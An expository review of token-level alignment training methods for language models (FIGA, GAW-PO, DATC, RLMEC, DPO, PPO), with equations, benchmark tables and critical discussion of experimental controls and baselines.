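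It first computes a gradient for each rejected token, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. It compares this with the direction that would make the paired preferred answer more likely, and with the average direction for all preferred answers in the dataset. The comparison is a dot product, which is positive when two directions agree, and GAW-PO takes the larger of the two results as the token's score, s. The weight is then

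$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the fraction lies between −1 and 1, the weights lie between about 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token therefore gets a weaker penalty than in DPO, but none escapes entirely.

In one published example, a rejected answer calls two chemical oxides "acidic", which is right for one and wrong for the other. The token "acid" gets a low weight where it is right and a high weight where it is wrong. Weights also tend to be high where an answer first goes wrong and low on the tokens that complete the mistake. FIGA's threshold can produce the reverse pattern, as with "Syd" and "ney".

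Dutulescu and colleagues trained the SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, against 39.86 for the starting model, 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for the best of the other methods. It came first on eight benchmarks but did worse than the starting model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

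This comparison is confounded because GAW-PO trained with a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. A second experiment used the same rate for both and varied β_DPO, which controls how strongly DPO keeps a model near its starting point. The two methods performed similarly when this constraint was strong. DPO performed best at a β_DPO of around 0.02 and had lost almost all of its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.82, at 0.002, beating DPO's best result.

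Much of this robustness comes from a weaker penalty. At 0.002, giving every rejected token GAW-PO's average weight of 0.489 scored 45.73, and random weights scored 44.46. Choosing the tokens well added 2.09 points over the uniform reduction, and more than half of that gain came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+. FIGA's β of 0.5 is a similar uniform reduction, but its ablations don't include a version that penalises random tokens, so they can't show how much the choice of tokens matters.

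In principle, GAW-PO handles harmless edits better than FIGA does, because penalising a good synonym should conflict with the preferred answer. But it needs more compute. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although the same weights can be reused across many runs. The weights also stay fixed as the model changes. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test open-ended conversation, FIGA's main intended use.

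### Token weights from a reward model

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when it applies one score to a whole answer. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses it in GRPO. Its method, DATC, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate whether making each token more or less likely would raise the score. DATC then gives larger weights, up to four times the average, to the tokens where GRPO's update should help most. It needs no edited answers, and the model learns from text it writes during training.

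On Qwen3-14B-Base after light SFT, DATC won 49.57% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and GRPO won 37.39%. On the version of Qwen that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, the gain was 0.86 points, less than the variation between runs. DATC increased GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%.

When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, the base model's AlpacaEval result fell to 32.62%, below GRPO with equal weights. Using only the size of the gradients, not their direction, reduced it to 1.53%. Poorly placed token weights can therefore be worse than equal ones, and random weights were also worse in the GAW-PO experiments.

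## How FIGA compares with reinforcement learning and other alignment methods

Guo and colleagues call FIGA a simplified version of reinforcement learning. To support this, they compare its loss with a pared-down form of PPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}=-\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{<t},X)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{<t},X)}\,A_t$$

Here ŷ is an answer the model wrote itself, and π_old is the model before the latest update. A_t is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse the token made the answer than the critic predicted. Training makes the token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

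At PPO's first update after the model writes an answer, π_θ and π_old are identical, so the ratio π_θ/π_old is 1 for every token and its gradient equals the gradient of log π_θ. PPO's step is then a sum of log-probability gradients, each multiplied by its token's advantage. FIGA's step has the same form but uses fixed weights instead of advantages, so it doesn't need a critic. The weight is 1 for a token that ChatGPT added, −0.5 for a removed token that FIGA penalises, and 0 for every other token.

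### What the analogy leaves out

PPO learns from answers that the model writes during training, so a token affects the update only when the model produces it. FIGA trains on every edit in its dataset, even if the model is unlikely to write those tokens.

In the earlier example, Alpaca gives Canberra a probability of 0.2 and Sydney 0.6. If a reward model scores Canberra 1 and everything else 0, the expected score is 0.2, so Canberra has an advantage of 0.8 and Sydney −0.2. Averaged over many samples, PPO's initial gradient for each token's logit is the token's probability times its advantage. The second column of figures is for a later stage of training, when Canberra has a probability of 0.95 and Sydney 0.03.

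| Push on the logit | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, PPO | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| Canberra, FIGA | +0.90 | +0.53 |
| Sydney, PPO | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Sydney, FIGA | −0.80 | −0.52 |

An advantage of training on corrections is that the model doesn't have to find the right answer first. This makes FIGA's early push towards Canberra more than five times as strong as PPO's. If Canberra's starting probability were 0.01, PPO's push would be only about 0.01.

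The late figures show FIGA's disadvantage. PPO's pushes weaken because the model rarely writes Sydney any more, while FIGA's keep more than half of their early strength. The FIGA figures are based on applying its probability threshold only once, before training. If FIGA checks the threshold at every step, its late pushes fall to +0.05 and −0.03, almost the same as PPO's. The threshold would then serve some of the same purpose as fresh sampling in PPO.

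Guo and colleagues also leave two of PPO's safeguards out of the formula "for convenience". The first is clipping, which commonly stops PPO from rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the model wrote the answer, and from penalising a token once its probability has fallen by 20%. PPO would stop penalising "Sydney" at 0.48 until the model wrote new answers. The second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. FIGA has neither, so it depends on small edits and a suitable learning rate to keep the model from changing too much.

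Imitation and reinforcement learning also differ less than the case for FIGA suggests. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution of the preference data. Reinforcement learning can also use more than one score per answer. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes RLHF with a reward for each sentence, which produced much less toxic text than RLHF with a single score and learned from fewer samples. FIGA's token-level signal is therefore compatible with reinforcement learning, and the choice between the two methods depends mostly on the resources each needs and where the training text comes from.

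### DPO's single weight

DPO's loss for a preferred answer Y⁺ and a rejected answer Y⁻ is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta_{\text{DPO}}\,\bigl(\Delta(Y^+)-\Delta(Y^-)\bigr),\qquad \Delta(Y)=\log \pi_\theta(Y\mid X)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(Y\mid X)$$

where π_ref is the frozen starting model, Δ(Y) is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and σ is the logistic function. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so the gradient gives every token in Y⁺ the same weight, β_DPO·σ(−m), and every token in Y⁻ minus that weight.

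Dutulescu and colleagues argue that DPO suppresses good text in rejected answers. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that DPO also indiscriminately learns weak text in preferred answers.

But DPO's weight, unlike FIGA's, starts at half of β_DPO and shrinks towards zero as the model comes to favour the preferred answer, so pairs that the model has already learned have little further effect.

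### The main experiment

Guo and colleagues trained Alpaca-7b with FIGA and five other methods: SFT, PPO, DPO, chain of hindsight (CoH) and RRHF. CoH labels answers as helpful or unhelpful and trains on both. RRHF combines SFT on the best answer with a loss for ranking several answers correctly. They ran PPO once on the SPA dataset and once on a larger set of 84,908 examples, reasoning that PPO needs more data because it learns by trial and error.

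The comparison uses seven scores for each model. The reward model rated answers to 3,608 test queries. Four scores came from the benchmarks MMLU, TruthfulQA, CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender, the last two of which test for social bias. ChatGPT rated answers from 1 to 10 on two sets of open-ended questions, Vicuna and WizardLM.

| Method | Reward score | TruthfulQA | Vicuna | WizardLM | Average | Average without TruthfulQA |
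|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 3.96 | 33.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 4.56 | 22.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 31.1 | 32.6 |
| PPO on SPA | 4.06 | 30.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| PPO on 84,908 examples | 4.54 | 36.7 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| CoH | 4.24 | 28.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| RRHF | 4.23 | 32.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| FIGA | 4.62 | 42.0 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 34.9 | 33.7 |

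Guo and colleagues' table of benchmark results doesn't include DPO. The published averages for CoH (32.7) and RRHF (31.3) are swapped. The averages shown here match the individual scores, and FIGA ranks first either way.

The size of FIGA's lead depends partly on TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, its lead over the larger PPO run falls from 1.8 points to 1.2, and its lead over SFT falls from 3.8 to 1.2. SFT also moves from below Alpaca to above it. Guo and colleagues used a version of TruthfulQA that checks whether the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The model doesn't write an answer, so a change in the score may not show up in what users read.

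The average also mixes scales. Guo and colleagues multiplied the reward score by ten and subtracted the CrowS-Pairs bias rate from 100, but they kept ChatGPT's ratings on a ten-point scale and averaged them with scores out of 100. A full point on the Vicuna rating therefore moves the average by only 0.14.

This choice puts FIGA at a disadvantage. If the two ratings were also multiplied by ten, FIGA would lead the larger PPO run by 4.1 points, and by 3.9 without TruthfulQA. Its lead over SFT would still be less than 1.5 without TruthfulQA. FIGA clearly beats this PPO run on open-ended answers. Its advantage over SFT comes mainly from TruthfulQA and, to a lesser extent, WinoGender.

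### How fair the comparison was

PPO looks like a weak baseline here. It trains the model to maximise the reward score, yet even the larger run finished at 4.54, slightly below SFT, which doesn't optimise that score. On SPA alone, PPO raised the score by only 0.10. Guo and colleagues used the default settings from an open-source library, OpenLLaMA2. Since they describe RLHF as sensitive to its settings, a better-tuned run might well have scored higher. The experiment is decent evidence that FIGA is easier to get working, but weaker evidence about which method is better when both work well.

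The reward score is also not an independent test. The same reward model selected the examples in SPA, and the test queries came from data used to train it. Its scores are probably more reliable on those queries as a result, but any quirks in its scoring could carry over from the training data to the test. SFT, CoH and RRHF may share this advantage, so the problem matters most for the comparison with Alpaca.

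Alpaca already averaged 3.96 on the test queries, about the same as the reference responses in SPA. By this measure, FIGA was trained on Alpaca's failures but tested mostly on queries that Alpaca handled well. An improvement on those queries suggests that training on failures didn't make the model's ordinary answers worse.

ChatGPT both wrote the revised responses and rated the Vicuna and WizardLM answers, so its ratings may have been biased towards wording like its own.

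### What people preferred

As a check on these automatic scores, Guo and colleagues showed three people pairs of answers to 30 Vicuna questions, one from FIGA and one from another model, and took the majority's choice. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of questions.

| FIGA against | FIGA's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57% | 39–73% |
| CoH | 57% | 39–73% |
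| Alpaca-7b | 73% | 56–86% |
| PPO on SPA | 73% | 56–86% |
| RRHF | 73% | 56–86% |
| DPO | 73% | 56–86% |
| PPO on 84,908 examples | 83% | 66–93% |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 25–58% |

The judges clearly preferred FIGA to Alpaca, DPO and both PPO models on these questions. FIGA beat SFT by 17 wins to 13, which could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues say FIGA outperformed all the baselines, but ChatGPT, one of those baselines, won 18 of its 30 comparisons with FIGA.

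The human judges also disagreed with the benchmark average about the other methods. SFT has the lowest average in the experiment, but it and CoH came closest to FIGA in the judges' comparisons. The larger PPO run has the second-highest average but did worst with the judges. The average is therefore a poor guide to which model people would rather use. ChatGPT's ratings of open-ended answers matched the judges' choices much better.

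In a smaller test, three people looked for faults in answers to 20 queries before and after FIGA training. Inaccurate answers fell from four to one (20% to 5%), and answers lacking detail fell from seven to two (35% to 10%). Structural faults fell from one to none, and there were no off-topic or harmful answers to begin with. The test did not compare FIGA with SFT, which might have fixed the same faults.

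### The missing control

The most informative missing experiment is plain SFT on the revised responses. Guo and colleagues define SFT as training on the reference response, so their baseline probably did that. If so, FIGA differs from it in both the text it learns from and how it weights the tokens. One of their ablations, which applied FIGA's token weights to the references, fills in a third combination:

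| Target text | Every token equal | FIGA's token weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reference response | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Revised response | Not reported | 34.9 |

With the references as targets, FIGA's token weights did no better on average than training the model to copy every token. FIGA's gains therefore depend on the revisions. Filling the empty cell, SFT on the revisions, would show how much the weights add. If that score were close to 34.9, the weights would be mostly unnecessary.

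The closest available evidence suggests that the weights help. Giving unchanged tokens some weight, which makes FIGA more like SFT on the revisions, lowered the average score, though mostly because of a drop on TruthfulQA. Guo and colleagues released SPA with the reference, initial and revised responses for each query, so anyone could now run the full test.

Other work shows that SFT on revisions can be competitive. *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization* (2024) trains a model to improve weak answers and leave good ones alone, then uses SFT on the results. It reports better performance than existing alignment methods on two benchmarks of open-ended questions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that SFT on light revisions also improved Llama, but less than training that contrasted the revisions with the original answers.

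### Edits inside reinforcement learning

Another option is to keep PPO and use edits to make its reward less coarse. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) had annotators make minimal edits to the worse answers in a preference dataset, then trained a token-level reward model on the edits. PPO with this reward model improved the win rate against a reference model by up to 5.1% compared with ordinary PPO.

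Zhao and Wen, who co-wrote the FIGA paper, took a similar route soon afterward with Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024). *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* introduces RLMEC, a method for reasoning tasks. RLMEC first collects wrong solutions from the model to be trained. Claude 2, a stronger model, receives each one with the correct solution, finds the first wrong step and rewrites the solution from there with as few changes as possible. A second language model learns to do the same job from these rewrites and then serves as the reward model.

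RLMEC scores each token in a solution using the probability that its reward model would keep that token when rewriting the solution. It subtracts 0.5 from the probability and clips the result to a range that depends on whether the solution is correct. For a wrong solution, the range is −0.1 to 0, so a token with a probability of 0.05 gets −0.1 and one with 0.9 gets 0. For a correct solution, the range is 0 to 0.5, so the second token would get 0.4. RLMEC therefore penalises only tokens with a probability below 0.5 in wrong solutions, and the penalty is at most 0.1.

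It then updates the model with PPO's clipped ratios and adds an imitation term. This term trains the model on the rewritten solution, with more weight on the tokens that edit distance marks as changed. The term resembles the part of FIGA that rewards tokens, except that unchanged tokens still get some weight.

Chen and colleagues included FIGA as a baseline on four question-answering tasks. All methods started from a model already fine-tuned for these tasks, and the figures are average accuracies.

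| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.89 | 64.70 |
| FIGA | 54.88 | 55.15 |
| PPO with one score per answer | 55.69 | 64.61 |
| DPO | 60.42 | 66.43 |
| SFT on the model's correct answers, plus reference solutions | 60.43 | 65.90 |
| SFT on the model's correct answers, plus Claude 2's rewrites | 60.76 | 66.05 |
| RLMEC | 62.12 | 68.61 |

FIGA made both models worse and scored below every other method. For the 7B model, most of the decline was on ARC, a set of science questions outside the training data, where accuracy fell from 56.27% to 46.21%. The 13B model also lost 15 points on ECQA, one of the two training tasks.

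The two SFT rows approximate a control missing from the FIGA paper. SFT on data that included minimally edited answers beat FIGA by 5.9 points at 7B and 10.9 at 13B, though the comparison isn't exact because the SFT models also trained on their own correct answers. Training on rewrites worked slightly better than training on references at both sizes, and on mathematics too, which modestly supports FIGA's choice of targets.

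The ablation of RLMEC shows how much the method depends on imitation. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and the last column covers the mathematics questions in MMLU.

| 13B model | ECQA | ARC | GSM8k | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Without token-level rewards | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
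| Imitation term only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Without the imitation term | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Reinforcement learning without RLMEC's imitation term left the model worse than it started on all four tests and almost unable to solve GSM8k problems. The imitation term alone produced more than half of RLMEC's gain on every test. Token-level rewards added less than 0.7 points on three tests and slightly lowered the score on the fourth. Rewarding corrected text also accounted for most of the gain in FIGA's own ablations.

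FIGA's poor result is puzzling, since RLMEC's imitation term is so similar to half of FIGA. The penalty is an obvious possible cause, because its standard weight in FIGA is 0.5, while RLMEC never goes above 0.1. Ignoring unchanged tokens could also hurt performance on reasoning tasks, where a model has to produce a whole chain of correct steps. But the main text of the RLMEC paper gives no settings for FIGA and leaves FIGA's mathematics results blank without explanation. Poor tuning could therefore explain the result, as it could for PPO in the FIGA paper. The tasks also have definite right answers, whereas Guo and colleagues designed FIGA mainly to make a chatbot's answers more helpful and less harmful.

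*Reasons to Reject?* (2024) uses written judgments, rather than edits, to detect and correct inappropriate content in an answer. With just 1,317 judgments and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its method beat the best baseline by 50.84 points on AlpacaEval. This result is more encouraging for fine-grained signals in general instruction-following, though it tests a different source of feedback from FIGA's.
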